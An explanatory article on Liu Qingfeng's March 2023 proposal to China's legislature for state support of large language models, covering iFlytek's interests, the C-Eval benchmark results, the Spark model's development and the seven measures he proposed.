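# Liu Qingfeng's March 2023 proposals on large AI models after ChatGPT

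## Who made the proposal, and what standing it had

In March 2023 Liu Qingfeng, the founder and chairman of the Chinese AI company iFlytek (科大讯飞), proposed that the Chinese state organise a national effort to build large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT. He made the proposal as a deputy to the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, during its annual session in Beijing. Most of the proposal's seven parts dealt with research, computing power, data and investment, with a smaller part about the effect of AI on jobs. It was formally a deputy's suggestion, a written recommendation that a state body must answer but can decline.

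A large language model is an artificial neural network that learns the patterns of language from a very large body of text and can then write text such as answers, summaries or computer code. "Large" refers to the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. 刘, 户 and colleagues (2023) note in *大模型关键技术与未来发展方向* that many researchers regard these models as the core engine of general AI, meaning a system able to handle the broad range of intellectual tasks that people handle. Most earlier AI did one job, such as recognising faces. In 2023 Liu used the term "cognitive large model", by which he and iFlytek meant a language model that understands, reasons and generates text as ChatGPT does. His call for a national plan for general AI, covering law and ethics as well as technology, is a separate proposal that China Trade News (2024) reported in March 2024.

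### Liu and iFlytek

Liu was in his fifth successive term as an NPC deputy in March 2023, according to 董 and 刘 (2023) in *加速构建创新生态 深化人工智能融合应用*, a China Securities Journal feature of 5 March that includes an interview with him. Terms last five years and his fifth began in 2023, so he had been a deputy since 2003. He still held both the seat and the chairmanship in March 2026, when 郑 and 杨 (2026) interviewed him at that year's session for *AI将成为全民智能助手*.

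Liu's company, iFlytek, is based in Anhui province and made its name in speech recognition. By early 2023 it also sold translation devices, voice recorders, office tools and in-car systems, but its education and medical products were most relevant to what Liu asked of the state. In education it sold software that marks schoolwork, and "learning machines", tablets that pupils use for study. In medicine it sold an assistant that proposes diagnoses to doctors in local clinics and checks their prescriptions. By the end of 2022, clinics in 380 counties and urban districts used it. Public bodies pay for many products of this kind, or at least set the rules for them. ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’*, an English-language round-up of delegates' proposals from March 2023, describes iFlytek as partly state-owned.

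Unlike most Chinese software firms, iFlytek faced US restrictions on its access to American technology. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), in force from 9 October 2019, added iFlytek and twenty-seven other Chinese organisations to the Entity List, a register of foreign bodies that need a licence to receive goods under US export control. Twenty of the organisations were police bodies in Xinjiang, including a police college. The other eight were technology companies, which the Bureau accused of enabling repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance of Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities there. The Bureau would consider licences for a short list of items case by case and presume denial for everything else.

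The listing came about three and a half years before the proposal and gave iFlytek its own reason to want a domestic technical base, meaning Chinese-made chips, storage, operating systems and software for training and running models. Liu told the China Securities Journal that iFlytek was already moving its learning products, its training servers and the servers that run finished models for customers onto Chinese technology.

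### What a deputy's suggestion can do

NPC deputies are part-time. Under the Deputies Law in force in March 2023, they kept their ordinary work and had the right to debate and vote at the session, join others in proposing bills, and make "suggestions, criticisms and opinions" on any area of public business. Wei (2025) prints this version of the law beside the 2025 revision in *Law on the Delegates to the National People's Congress*.

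A deputy's vote counts for less than it would in most parliaments. NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature, says in its *FAQs* that it is fair to describe the full NPC as a rubber stamp, since it has never voted down an item on its agenda. But an individual deputy can put a matter before officials in two ways.

A bill needs the backing of a whole delegation or at least thirty deputies, and it calls for action by the legislature itself, nearly always to pass or amend a law. NPC Observer's *The Case of Dwindling NPC Delegate Bills* (2025) explains that a suggestion needs one signature and usually goes to an administrative agency. The press accounts of Liu's proposal describe him as recommending measures on his own and mention no co-sponsors.

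A bill might not have given Liu's proposals much more weight, since bills from deputies hardly ever reach a vote either. According to NPC Observer's *What Happens to the Delegate Bills Introduced During Annual NPC Sessions?* (2024), only one such bill in 45 years, in 1993, was recommended for consideration by the full NPC at the same session. The rest go to specialist committees, which consult the relevant agencies and report back late in the year. In 2023, deputies submitted a bill for an Artificial Intelligence Law, citing safety, ethics and privacy. The committee that handled it promised to study the issues and to press for a place in the legislative programme "when the conditions are ripe."

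Liu was mostly asking for things that ministries do, such as funding research, building computing centres and pooling data. A suggestion to the agencies of the State Council, China's cabinet, is the natural way to request them.

Staff of the NPC's Standing Committee, the smaller body that acts between sessions, then sort the suggestions and assign each to an organisation with authority over its subject. Under article 42 of the law then in force, that organisation had to consult the deputy and reply within three months of the assignment, or within six if the suggestion was wide-ranging and hard to deal with. *How are deputies' suggestions handled?* (Kong, 2026), an account by an official of the NPC office responsible, gives the same deadlines and puts the assignment meeting for the 2025 session on 26 March. If the 2023 calendar was similar, Liu's reply would have been due in late June or,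 more likely, in late September, given how many departments his programme touched. The organisation does not have to adopt any part of a suggestion.

The number of suggestions also limits what any one of them can achieve. Huang (2023), in *NPC Standing Committee receives 271 motions, 8,500 suggestions*, reported that deputies had submitted 271 bills and 8,500 suggestions by 12 March 2023. That is nearly three suggestions for each of the roughly 3,000 deputies.

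It is unclear whether Liu received a substantive answer. The law required the authorities to publish a general report on how they had handled suggestions, rather than each reply. The Chinese newspaper accounts date from 5 to 10 March, months before an answer was due, and do not name the ministry that was to give one.

### The first session after ChatGPT

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within two months it had 100 million monthly users, making it the fastest-growing consumer application up to that time, according to 张 and 李 (2023). The NPC session that opened on 5 March 2023 was the first since ChatGPT's release. The South China Morning Post's *China is playing catch-up in a ChatGPT world, Chinese lawmaker says* called ChatGPT a "hot topic" of the "two sessions", the concurrent meetings of the NPC and the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference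 (CPPCC), an advisory body.

Others also made proposals about AI. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security firm 360 and a CPPCC member, had already told 彭 (2023), in *AI大模型技术攻关需产研协同创新*, that China should pair large technology companies with leading research institutes, on the model of Microsoft and OpenAI. Zhu Songchun, a computer scientist at Peking University, went much further. In ChinaTalk's translation, he wanted the state to give general AI the status it had once given "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the programme that produced China's nuclear weapons and its first satellite. Liu's proposal looks fairly practical by comparison, since it was about catching up with a product that already existed.

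It was still a marked change for Liu. His eight suggestions to the NPC a year earlier covered AI in education, health care and elderly care, according to China Daily's *Suggestions and proposals from tech entrepreneurs* (2022). Zhang (2022) reports that Liu wanted the Ministry of Education to work with top companies on standards for a new generation of classroom and study devices, and wanted public budgets, schools and households to set money aside to buy them. He asked for AI in the management of chronic disease, for hospitals to accept each other's test results, and for more research on companion robots for old people. He also proposed a platform to screen young people for depression, with public medical insurance covering the fee.

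These were all uses of AI, several of them close to things iFlytek sold. In 2023 Liu was talking about the underlying technology and China's place in an international contest, but he still raised the older themes. In the interview of 5 March he also proposed that clinic software be required to include AI warnings of missed diagnoses and wrong prescriptions.

### A launch date already set

On 23 February 2023, ten days before that interview appeared, iFlytek staff met fund managers and brokers in Beijing. The first question in the minutes, 科大讯飞's *投资者关系活动记录表* (2023), was whether iFlytek would release a consumer product like ChatGPT. Staff answered that the company's learning machines and office products would be the first to use the technology, and that it expected to release them on 6 May 2023.

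The company then set out why it was well placed. It ran the country's only national key laboratory for cognitive intelligence and had its own data centre at headquarters. It held more than 50 terabytes of text from the industries it served, and its users generated over a billion interactions a day. The company also said it had made models with around ten billion parameters run almost a thousand times faster.

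By 6 March, the day after the NPC opened, investors were treating the May launch date as settled. The minutes of that day's meeting, a second *投资者关系活动记录表* (2023) from 科大讯飞, record one investor asking how fast sales of learning machines would grow in 2023, given the launch. Revenue from the devices had risen 53 per cent in 2022, and the company expected faster growth. Another investor quoted the passage on county-level health care in that year's government work report, the premier's annual statement of policy, and asked how the medical assistant was doing. Investors evidently considered state policy and iFlytek's prospects together.

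科大讯飞's *2025年年度报告* (2026) gives 6 May 2023, the promised day, as the release date of its large language model, Spark (also known as SparkDesk). When Liu asked the state to back cognitive large models, his company was two months from selling products built on one, and had told investors so. The printed interview of 5 March does not mention the launch.

Newspapers printed Liu's company title beside his name, so readers could see his business interest. Deputies keep their other jobs, and proposals that touch on their own industries are to be expected. The newspaper page that carried Liu's seven measures also reported that Lei Jun, the chairman of Xiaomi, had asked for looser rules on modifying cars and hoped to have Xiaomi's first car in mass production in the first half of 2024. The law in force in March 2023 forbade deputies to use their office for personal gain by interfering in particular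 court cases, or in tenders and similar business dealings. A general recommendation on industrial policy seems to fall outside that wording. A ban on disguised commercial activity came only with the law's 2025 revision.

Not everything in the programme favoured iFlytek. Public computing centres would most help universities and start-ups without data centres, some of which were possible rivals. Other parts closely suited the company, especially the support for Chinese hardware and the idea that leading enterprises should head the national research effort.

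Liu's interest in the proposals matters most in judging how far to trust his account of the problem. In February his company assured investors that it had secured its position in algorithms, data and computing power. In March he told the public that China's models were well behind ChatGPT and that the state should supply computing power and data. The two statements are compatible, since one is about a firm and the other about a country, but each suited its audience. Liu's estimate of the gap therefore needs support from a source with less to gain.

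### The surviving accounts

The full text of the suggestion does not appear to be public. The available sources are a few press summaries and interviews, which include different details. The most complete is a 10 March article in the trade newspaper China Electronics News (中国电子报, 2023), which covers all seven measures. The China Securities Journal interview includes more of Liu's own words and reasons. *NPC deputy calls for more efforts toward China's large language models* (Ma, 2023) has only a few paragraphs in English, on research and industrial uses.

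The gaps affect any judgement about how much attention Liu paid to the risks of AI. 中国电子报 and the South China Morning Post report his call for the state to study which occupations AI might displace, but Ma, the China Securities Journal interview and the translated summary in ChinaTalk omit it. The ChinaTalk summary does include the condition that data sharing should rest on law and compliance, which the fuller Chinese account leaves out.

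## Why Liu said China was behind OpenAI

Press accounts agree on why Liu thought China was behind. He told the China Securities Journal that several Chinese institutions and companies had released large models but had not really completed the full training sequence of pre-training a general model, supervised training on prompted tasks, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He said the models still had a "significant gap" with ChatGPT in intelligence.

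中国电子报 printed nearly the same sentence five days later, so both newspapers were probably working from the same text. The South China Morning Post's English version left out supervised training and described China's models as "far behind the best competitors", which is stronger than Liu's Chinese wording.

In Liu's view, China's main problem was method. His complaint was that Chinese laboratories had not yet combined the steps that turn a language model into something like ChatGPT, not that they had no models or only small ones. This diagnosis is fairly hopeful, because a laboratory can learn a method much faster than a country can build a chip industry. Liu did, however, also ask for domestic chips and public computing power.

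### How the three kinds of training work

OpenAI has never published full details of how it trained ChatGPT, but its 2022 paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the same sequence for an earlier model, InstructGPT. To see what each kind of training adds, suppose a user types, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets?"

In pre-training, the first stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a vast amount of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its parameters after each batch to make the right words more likely. The model picks up grammar, many facts and some ability to reason. It will have processed thousands of pages about ibuprofen, but it has been trained only to continue a text. Given the user's question, it might add another one ("And is it safe with alcohol?"), because questions on web pages often come in lists, or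 it might produce the sort of guess that a stranger would post on a forum. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) notes that users had to search for a prompt that would lead the model to the kind of text they wanted. Pre-training is still necessary, because a few thousand sample answers cannot teach a model both a language and pharmacology.

Supervised training on prompted tasks teaches the model the form of a reply. A prompt is the text that a user gives the model. The term was still new in March 2023, and 中国电子报 told its readers that a prompt mainly serves to display a dialogue box, apparently confusing it with the prompt on a computer screen. People write good answers to a wide range of prompts, and the model trains on these pairs until it produces similar answers. It then answers the ibuprofen question as a request for advice. However,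 "Yes, that is fine" also has the form of an answer, and the model still has no direct information about which of two plausible replies people would prefer.

RLHF supplies that information. The model writes several replies to the same question, and human raters rank them. One reply might be an unqualified yes, and another might be a refusal to discuss medicines. A better one would explain that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make some tablets less effective, and suggest asking a pharmacist. A separate program, the reward model, learns from many such rankings to predict how highly people would rate a new reply. The language model then answers new prompts, and training shifts it towards replies with high predicted ratings.

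*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models* reports that people generally preferred a small InstructGPT model, trained with RLHF, to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI's researchers also found that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints in instructions more reliably. A model trained without RLHF may contain as much information as one trained with it, but it is less likely to give users the answer they want.

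However, RLHF does not make a model truthful, because it rewards answers that raters like, and a rater who knows little about medicines may like a confident mistake. It also adds little knowledge, which still has to come from pre-training.

### What Liu measured and what he asserted

In March 2023 Liu offered no measurements of the "significant gap", although it was measurable. Neither Chinese newspaper account contains a test score, the name of a Chinese model or an estimate of the gap in months. It was public knowledge that Chinese organisations had released several models. Liu's statement that they had not completed the training sequence concerned work inside other laboratories, which outsiders could only partly check.

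Liu told the China Securities Journal that if China could not follow quickly, it would be on the defensive in international competition in the digital economy, in human-computer interaction and "even" in some fields of scientific research. He gave no date and did not explain how this would happen. The claim about science was more speculative, and he hedged it. The forecast seems to rest on his view, which both newspapers quote, that general-purpose cognitive AI might prove the greatest single leap in the history of AI. If ChatGPT became an assistant in every industry, as he expected, whoever controlled such assistants would have an advantage in all of them.

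Liu was a company chairman asking for state support, so he stood to benefit if the gap between China and OpenAI looked large. The best check from that spring on his claim is an exam.

### The C-Eval results of May 2023

On 15 May 2023, Huang, Bai and colleagues published *C-Eval*, the first comprehensive Chinese-language test of large models' knowledge and reasoning. They came from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tsinghua University, the University of Edinburgh and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and had no evident stake in iFlytek.

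The test has 13,948 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects, from middle-school physics to the qualifying exams for doctors, lawyers and civil servants. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. A model can do well on a famous exam only because the answers were in its training text. To reduce that risk, Huang and colleagues avoided the national exams and collected mock papers and small local tests, mostly from PDF and Word files. They also kept the answers to the main test set private.

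The paper tested eleven models. The table shows the percentage of questions that OpenAI's two models and three from Chinese universities answered correctly without being given worked examples.

| Model | Developer | Science and engineering | Social science | Humanities | All subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 65.2 | 74.7 | 62.5 | 66.4 |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 49.0 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 51.0 |
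| GLM-130B | Tsinghua | 36.7 | 55.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
| ChatGLM-6B | Tsinghua | 33.3 | 48.3 | 41.3 | 38.9 |
| MOSS | Fudan | 31.6 | 37.0 | 33.4 | 33.1 |

Liu was right that there was a gap. GPT-4, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, all American models developed mainly for English, took the top three places in a Chinese exam. The best Chinese model, GLM-130B, scored seven points below ChatGPT, the product Liu had named. Guessing would earn 25 per cent, and GLM-130B's margin above that was about three-quarters of ChatGPT's.

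The gap also varied by subject. GLM-130B nearly matched ChatGPT in the humanities and social science but scored twelve points lower in science and engineering. Huang and colleagues concluded that some Chinese-oriented models had narrowed the gap in knowledge, but that reasoning was harder to acquire. On eight difficult subjects in mathematics, physics and chemistry, most models did little better than chance, while GPT-4 scored 53.3 per cent.

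GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, four days after 中国电子报 printed Liu's diagnosis. It led GLM-130B by 22 points, about three times ChatGPT's lead. By the end of that month, China would have looked much further behind when compared with OpenAI's best model instead of with ChatGPT as Liu knew it.

The results give less support to Liu's explanation of the gap. MOSS, from Fudan University, followed a training procedure similar to ChatGPT's, yet it scored eleven points below GLM-130B. It was also much smaller, with 16 billion parameters against 130 billion. Multiple-choice exams mostly test what a model learned in pre-training, so C-Eval could not show much of what RLHF adds to a conversation. Still, MOSS is evidence that following all the steps was not enough to catch up.

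*From GLM-130B to ChatGLM* also weakens the claim that nobody in China had completed the sequence. In it, the Tsinghua computer scientist 东 (2023) traced his group's path from GLM-130B through a supervised version to ChatGLM, a chat model that was in beta testing by May. Liu's phrase, 走通, means getting all the way through, but he may have meant doing it successfully, in which case a weak model like MOSS would not count against him. Read literally, his claim was out of date by May at the latest.

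C-Eval did not cover the commercial models of Baidu, Alibaba and iFlytek. The companies had not opened them to general access, and Huang and colleagues were not authorised to test them and publish the results. The scores therefore cover only the Chinese models that outsiders could examine, which may not have been the best ones. They are also out of date. By November 2026, the top score on LLM Reference's *C-Eval* page, which tracks results on the test, was 92.8, which the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for one of its own models.

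### Spark and a moving target

Liu's public tone changed once iFlytek had a product. On 6 May 2023 he launched Spark in front of an audience, having it mark student essays and make up stories about Confucius attending the 2008 Olympics. *iFlytek launches SparkDesk to rival ChatGPT* (Ma, 2023) reported that the aim was to exceed ChatGPT in Chinese and match it in English.

China Daily's *iFlytek chairman* reports that twelve days later, at a conference in Tianjin, Liu set an October deadline for Spark to match ChatGPT overall and surpass "the current version" in Chinese. That wording fixed the target at the ChatGPT of May 2023, regardless of what OpenAI released later.

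In the same speech, Liu admitted two limits of large models in general. Their knowledge becomes outdated because pre-training ends on a certain date, and they can get factual questions wrong. He also said that Spark had already passed ChatGPT in text generation, answering knowledge questions and mathematics. China Daily reported no test supporting this. The claim was bold, because ten weeks earlier he had described a significant gap between the country's models and ChatGPT, and C-Eval, published three days before the speech, had found the Chinese models weakest in mathematical subjects. C-Eval had not tested Spark, so the claim could have been true, but nobody outside the company could tell from the evidence he gave.

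iFlytek declared the target met in October 2023, with version 3.0 of Spark. The company said it was level with ChatGPT overall and ahead in Chinese, among other things. The comparison was with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and the verdict was iFlytek's own. By then GPT-4 had been available for seven months.

Liu Cong, who ran iFlytek's research institute, was more candid the following month. *Dialogue with iFLYTEK Liu Cong* (Zhou, 2023) quotes him as saying that a gap remained between the top Chinese and foreign models in overall strength and platform capabilities. He thought GPT-3.5 was good enough for most people, but demanding users had become used to GPT-4, which could call on other programs without being told to when a problem was complicated. He expected catching up to be a "protracted war", with obstacles in algorithms, chips, data and the pace of revision. iFlytek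 planned to match GPT-4 in the first half of 2024.

Liu Cong's account of the gap is better than the one Liu Qingfeng gave in March because it describes a competitor that kept adding abilities. Liu Qingfeng's account described a known sequence of training, which a company can finish, and iFlytek considered that training complete.

iFlytek made its next comparison early, on 30 January 2024, when it released Spark 3.5 and measured it against GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had announced the previous November. In its first-quarter report, 科大讯飞 (2024) stated that Spark was better than GPT-4 Turbo at language understanding, mathematics and spoken interaction, and reached 96 per cent of its level in writing code. In tasks that combine text and images, it reached 91 per cent of the level of GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model. The report does not identify the tests or who ran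 them, and a percentage of a rival's score means little without knowing how hard the questions were. The most believable claim may be that iFlytek beat OpenAI's Whisper V3 across a first group of 37 languages in speech recognition, its old speciality.

### The gap in late 2026

The gap between the best Chinese and American models on general tests has since narrowed a lot. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites estimates from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence that Chinese models trailed by an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, then by 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June. On 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent, another record low, and credited a growing group of Chinese developers as well as DeepSeek.

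Such averages can hide large differences. In July a British-American study of skill at cyberattacks scored Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model from Moonshot AI, at 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The gap also looks worse when measured in time than in the headline percentages. On 27 November 2026 Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors. A gap of 3 per cent is compatible with a lag of several months, especially on tests where all the leading models score highly.

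iFlytek's own place is harder to fix. On 22 October 2026 it released Spark-X2.6 and made the model open-source. People's Daily's *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026) gives its size as 293 billion parameters, about 30 billion of them active at a time, and repeats the company's claim of breakthroughs in coding and in agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks by themselves. An earlier version, Spark X2, did well in a test that a Guangdong newspaper's education institute ran on eight models in June, using that year's college entrance exam. It scored above 700 in both the science and the history track, according to 中金在线's *8款大模型同场高考，讯飞星火物理类、历史类双线站上700分* (2026), a rather promotional article on a stock-market site. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was among the eight. School exams are iFlytek's home ground, though, and they are no longer where the leading models compete.

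In August 2026, Liu conceded a lag in coding and agents, telling investors that iFlytek seemed to have been partly absent from that wave because of Chinese chips' limits in training on very long texts. The columnist 唐辰同学 (2026) reports in *刘庆峰交出科大讯飞半张AI答卷* that Liu also ruled out spending without regard to cost solely to raise the model's peak performance, even if Spark attracted outside funding.

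## The seven measures Liu asked the state to take

Liu wanted the state to plan seven things together: research, industrial uses, hardware, computing power, data, jobs and investment. According to 中国电子报, he expected this to take Chinese cognitive large models from catching up with foreign ones to matching them, and then to leading in some areas. The newspaper accounts give no budget, deadline or responsible ministry for any of the measures, so readers often have to infer who would pay.

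### A research alliance and its first customers

The first measure was a research alliance. According to Ma, Liu described work on products like ChatGPT as a continuing project that needs large investment. He wanted companies, universities and state laboratories to share this work for the long term. Leading companies would head the alliance, and a state special project (a centrally funded programme with a set technical goal) would coordinate and support it.

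Zhou Hongyi of 360 gave a fuller reason for pairing companies with research institutes. 彭 reports Zhou's view that OpenAI concentrated on research while Microsoft contributed engineering and a feel for products, and that user feedback then helps improve the model. This is a decent argument for putting a company in charge, since a university laboratory has few users to learn from. But a company leading a public programme can steer it towards its own products, and its rivals have little reason to share their best methods. The press accounts do not cover who would own the results. iFlytek could have joined both as a leading company and as the operator of the national key laboratory for cognitive intelligence.

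Liu's second measure called for demonstration projects that other places could copy, so that the models would come into use quickly. In the China Securities Journal interview he named the fields of education, medicine, office work, human-computer interaction and AI-generated content, and the South China Morning Post adds the legal system. Schools, clinics and courts mostly spend public money, so the state would have been the main customer as well as the sponsor.

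Liu's medical proposals that week show how this might work. He suggested adding automated patient follow-up calls to the national specification for basic public health services. The calls would count towards a family doctor's workload once the machine did the job as well as a person. By then iFlytek's diagnostic assistant had served 56,000 local doctors, which made it an obvious candidate for the work.

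In March 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Liu had already urged other regions to copy the medical AI of Anhui, iFlytek's home province, according to EqualOcean's *IFLYTEK Chairman Proposes to Optimize Educational and Medical Services with AI*. He was still pursuing the idea in March 2026, when he told 郑 and 杨 that basic public health services should include AI.

The state did promote AI across the economy in the following years. The government work report of March 2024 announced an "AI Plus" campaign, and in 2025 the State Council issued detailed opinions on it. *中美人工智能赋能产业发展的现状、趋势及政策建议* (许, 2025) describes the opinions as covering science, industry, public welfare and governance. Many companies and officials wanted the same thing as Liu, so neither document is evidence of his influence.

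iFlytek did very well out of demonstration projects, at least by Liu's own figures. In China Daily's *Applications drive iFlytek's smart tech expansion* (2026), he says the company built about 70 per cent of China's demonstration zones for AI in education, and supplies over 90 per cent of the AI applications in 800 counties and districts that use AI to improve local diagnosis. Of all the measures, this one was closest to iFlytek's existing business.

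### Chips, computing centres and data

The third measure was state support for a domestic technical base. Liu argued that research on large models, and services built on them, could continue safely over the long term only on Chinese storage, processors and operating systems. Without its own core technology, he said, China would be building a tower "in someone else's yard". Neither Chinese newspaper account gives the form or cost of this support.

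Fourth, Liu asked for heavy public investment in national and local computing centres. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, which few universities or young companies can afford. He wanted the centres' capacity to be allocated by open challenge (揭榜挂帅), a Chinese method of commissioning research in which an authority publishes a problem and invites any capable team to take it on. The method is meant to let little-known groups compete with famous institutes.

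Liu was asking for more of an existing policy. 郑州晚报 (2023) reports that the Ministry of Science and Technology opened applications for public AI computing platforms in February 2023, the month before his proposal. By July the ministry had approved nine platforms and allowed another sixteen to begin preparations, one of them at the national supercomputing centre in Zhengzhou.

Local governments built computing centres too. Beijing started work on its public platform on 15 September 2023 and switched on a cluster rated at 3,500P (one P is a thousand trillion calculations a second) in March 2024, according to Beijing Daily (2025). The platform later reached 10,000P. The newspaper's account does not mention Liu.

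Open challenges also spread. Liu had proposed them as a way to choose who could use public computers, but later ones were meant to produce better computers. One task list, *算力强基揭榜行动任务榜单*, called for a system by 2026 that could train models with a trillion parameters on ten thousand chips, run stably for at least thirty days and spend at least 95 per cent of its time on useful training.

iFlytek found business in public centres as well. 科大讯飞's *2023 年年度报告* states that the company had entered the national market for AI computing centres, offering to supply the hardware and software and help run them. By August 2026 it wanted to be a tenant. The columnist 唐辰同学 reports that iFlytek planned to rent computing power instead of buying it, partly from facilities that it would build jointly with governments.

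The fifth measure was a national data platform, which would gather basic training data and set rules for sharing it. For comparison, Liu said ChatGPT had learned from the internet and from electronic books in American public libraries. OpenAI had not disclosed which books it used, so his claim about libraries was unproven. But his general point was sound, because pre-training needs a huge amount of good text and a single company can collect only some of it.

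The platform's effect on iFlytek would have depended on whose data it held. On 9 March 2023, the day before 中国电子报 printed the seven measures, investors asked the company about its advantage in data, and it again cited its 50 terabytes of industry text, according to 科大讯飞's minutes. If the platform held only public material, iFlytek could have used it for general pre-training and kept its specialised text to itself. But iFlytek would have been among those with the most to lose if companies had to contribute their data. Liu spoke of "basic" data, which suggests that the platform would have held only public material, though the press accounts do not make this clear.

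According to the same minutes, iFlytek had won a 550 million yuan contract to build Anhui's province-wide government data platform and hoped to sell similar systems elsewhere. The platform was for sharing records among public offices, not for training models, but it gave the company experience that might have helped it bid for a national platform.

That month the central authorities announced plans for a National Data Bureau to coordinate the sharing and development of data, and it opened in October 2023. The bureau had a much wider remit than Liu's platform, including the basic rules for data as an economic resource, and was announced too soon after his suggestion to be a response to it.

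### Jobs and investors

The sixth measure was research into the jobs that AI might displace, with matching changes to the rules on re-employment.

In the seventh measure, on private money, Liu wanted industrial investment funds to try agreements like those between OpenAI and shareholders such as Microsoft. An ordinary venture fund buys part of a company and keeps its share of the gains, however large, until it sells. Most funds have to return money to their own backers after a fixed number of years, so they tend to press for a sale or a stock-market listing.

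When OpenAI announced its profit-making arm in March 2019, it capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment and said it expected lower multiples in later rounds. Any returns above the cap would go to the non-profit that controlled the company.

Microsoft made a much larger investment in OpenAI in January 2023, but the companies did not publish the terms. The news site Semafor reported that the deal then under discussion would give Microsoft three-quarters of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment, and then a 49 per cent stake. This was probably the "new model" Liu had in mind.

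Liu argued, in a single line in 中国电子报, that such agreements would make it easier for founding teams and key engineers to work towards their dream for the long term, but he did not explain how. Presumably an investor with a limited claim has less reason to force an early sale or take control, which gives the researchers more time. 袁 (2025), in *风投业如何助力中国人工智能产业实现更好发展*, finds that Chinese venture capital for AI does suffer from short-term thinking and from investors who rush in and out together, and also recommends learning from OpenAI's development.

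OpenAI's ceiling was poorly suited to that purpose, though. It was meant to keep the company to its public mission, and the surplus went to a charity, not to the founders or engineers. A Chinese agreement that gave the surplus to the founding team would have been a different arrangement, despite the similar name.

OpenAI did not keep the arrangement Liu recommended either. In December 2024 the company said that investors wanted conventional shares at the scale of funding it now needed. In October 2025 it turned its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and gave investors ordinary shares with no cap on returns. Microsoft received about 27 per cent, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent and control of the board. The arrangement ended two and a half years after Liu recommended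 it because it made raising very large sums harder, and Chinese developers of large models also need very large sums.

### Catching up on Chinese chips

Liu wanted China to catch up quickly and to train its models on domestic hardware, but these aims were hard to pursue at once. By his own diagnosis, China mainly lacked method, which laboratories learn by running many experiments. In 2023 they could run experiments faster on chips from the American company Nvidia, because nearly all the software for training large models already worked on them.

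Ma (2023), in *Quotes from tech biz leaders at 7th WIC*, reports Liu as saying in May 2023 that China should both develop independent and controllable platforms and learn from advanced technology around the world. These aims are compatible, since China can use ideas from abroad on Chinese machines. But this is difficult because new ideas usually arrive as software written for Nvidia's machines.

iFlytek seems to have caught up first and moved its training afterwards. It began its large-model project in December 2022 and released Spark the following May. On 24 October 2023, the day it declared that Spark had matched GPT-3.5, it opened Feixing-1 (飞星一号), a cluster of ten thousand Chinese chips that it had built with Huawei. Spark 3.5, which followed in January 2024, was in 科大讯飞's words the first model open to the general public that a developer had trained on an entirely domestic platform. The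 earlier versions of Spark, including the one that met Liu's October deadline, must therefore have depended at least partly on foreign hardware.

The move was slow. iFlytek and Huawei assigned several hundred people to it, who spent much of their effort on the library of basic routines that a chip runs during training. Most of these routines are available ready-made for Nvidia's chips, but on another chip engineers have to write or tune them, check that the results agree, and then get thousands of chips to share the work efficiently. 唐辰同学 puts the delay at three to six months for each major new algorithm. If important methods appear twice a year, a company with that delay can spend much of its time adapting them to its chips.

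It was also expensive. iFlytek's 2023 profit, excluding one-off items, fell by 72 per cent to 118 million yuan. The company attributed the fall largely to investment in core technology and in replacing foreign components, according to TechNode's *iFlytek chair delivers confident speech to employees despite projected net profit fall* (2024). Government subsidies added 404 million yuan to its results that year, more than three times the profit from its ordinary business, and 636 million in 2025. The subsidies were for national projects iFlytek had undertaken, so the state was already paying for some of the kind of work Liu wanted it to support.

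Liu reported that iFlytek's engineering had raised efficiency from 30 to 84 per cent in reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, where a model works through many written steps before it answers. Efficiency rose from 30 to 93 per cent for "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of their network for each piece of text. 唐辰同学 does not say what 100 per cent represents. The baseline is most likely an equivalent Nvidia system, in which case the remaining efficiency loss on these tasks is small.

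Training on very long texts was harder. A model that works on a large body of computer code has to keep a lot of information in memory and fetch it constantly, and Chinese chips move data to and from memory more slowly. *国产大模型加速走进教育一线* (梁, 2026) reports that Liu said such training ran slowly and did not fit. In October 2026 he announced that iFlytek had made this training four times as efficient by splitting long tasks among chips and adjusting the split to the length of the task. It had also trained a model for code and agents on texts of a million tokens, or word fragments, using only Chinese chips.

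Two months earlier, iFlytek had admitted to a roughly fivefold gap with Nvidia's H200 in training on texts above 256,000 tokens, complex agent tasks and code. A fourfold gain would close most of that gap if both figures measured the same work, but iFlytek has not shown that they do. The H200 is also an outdated benchmark, since Nvidia had released a newer generation of chips by 2025. Liu argued that at least 90 per cent of uses in education, medicine, cars and state-owned companies do not need such long texts. That is plausible for iFlytek's customers, but much less so for a country trying to match OpenAI.

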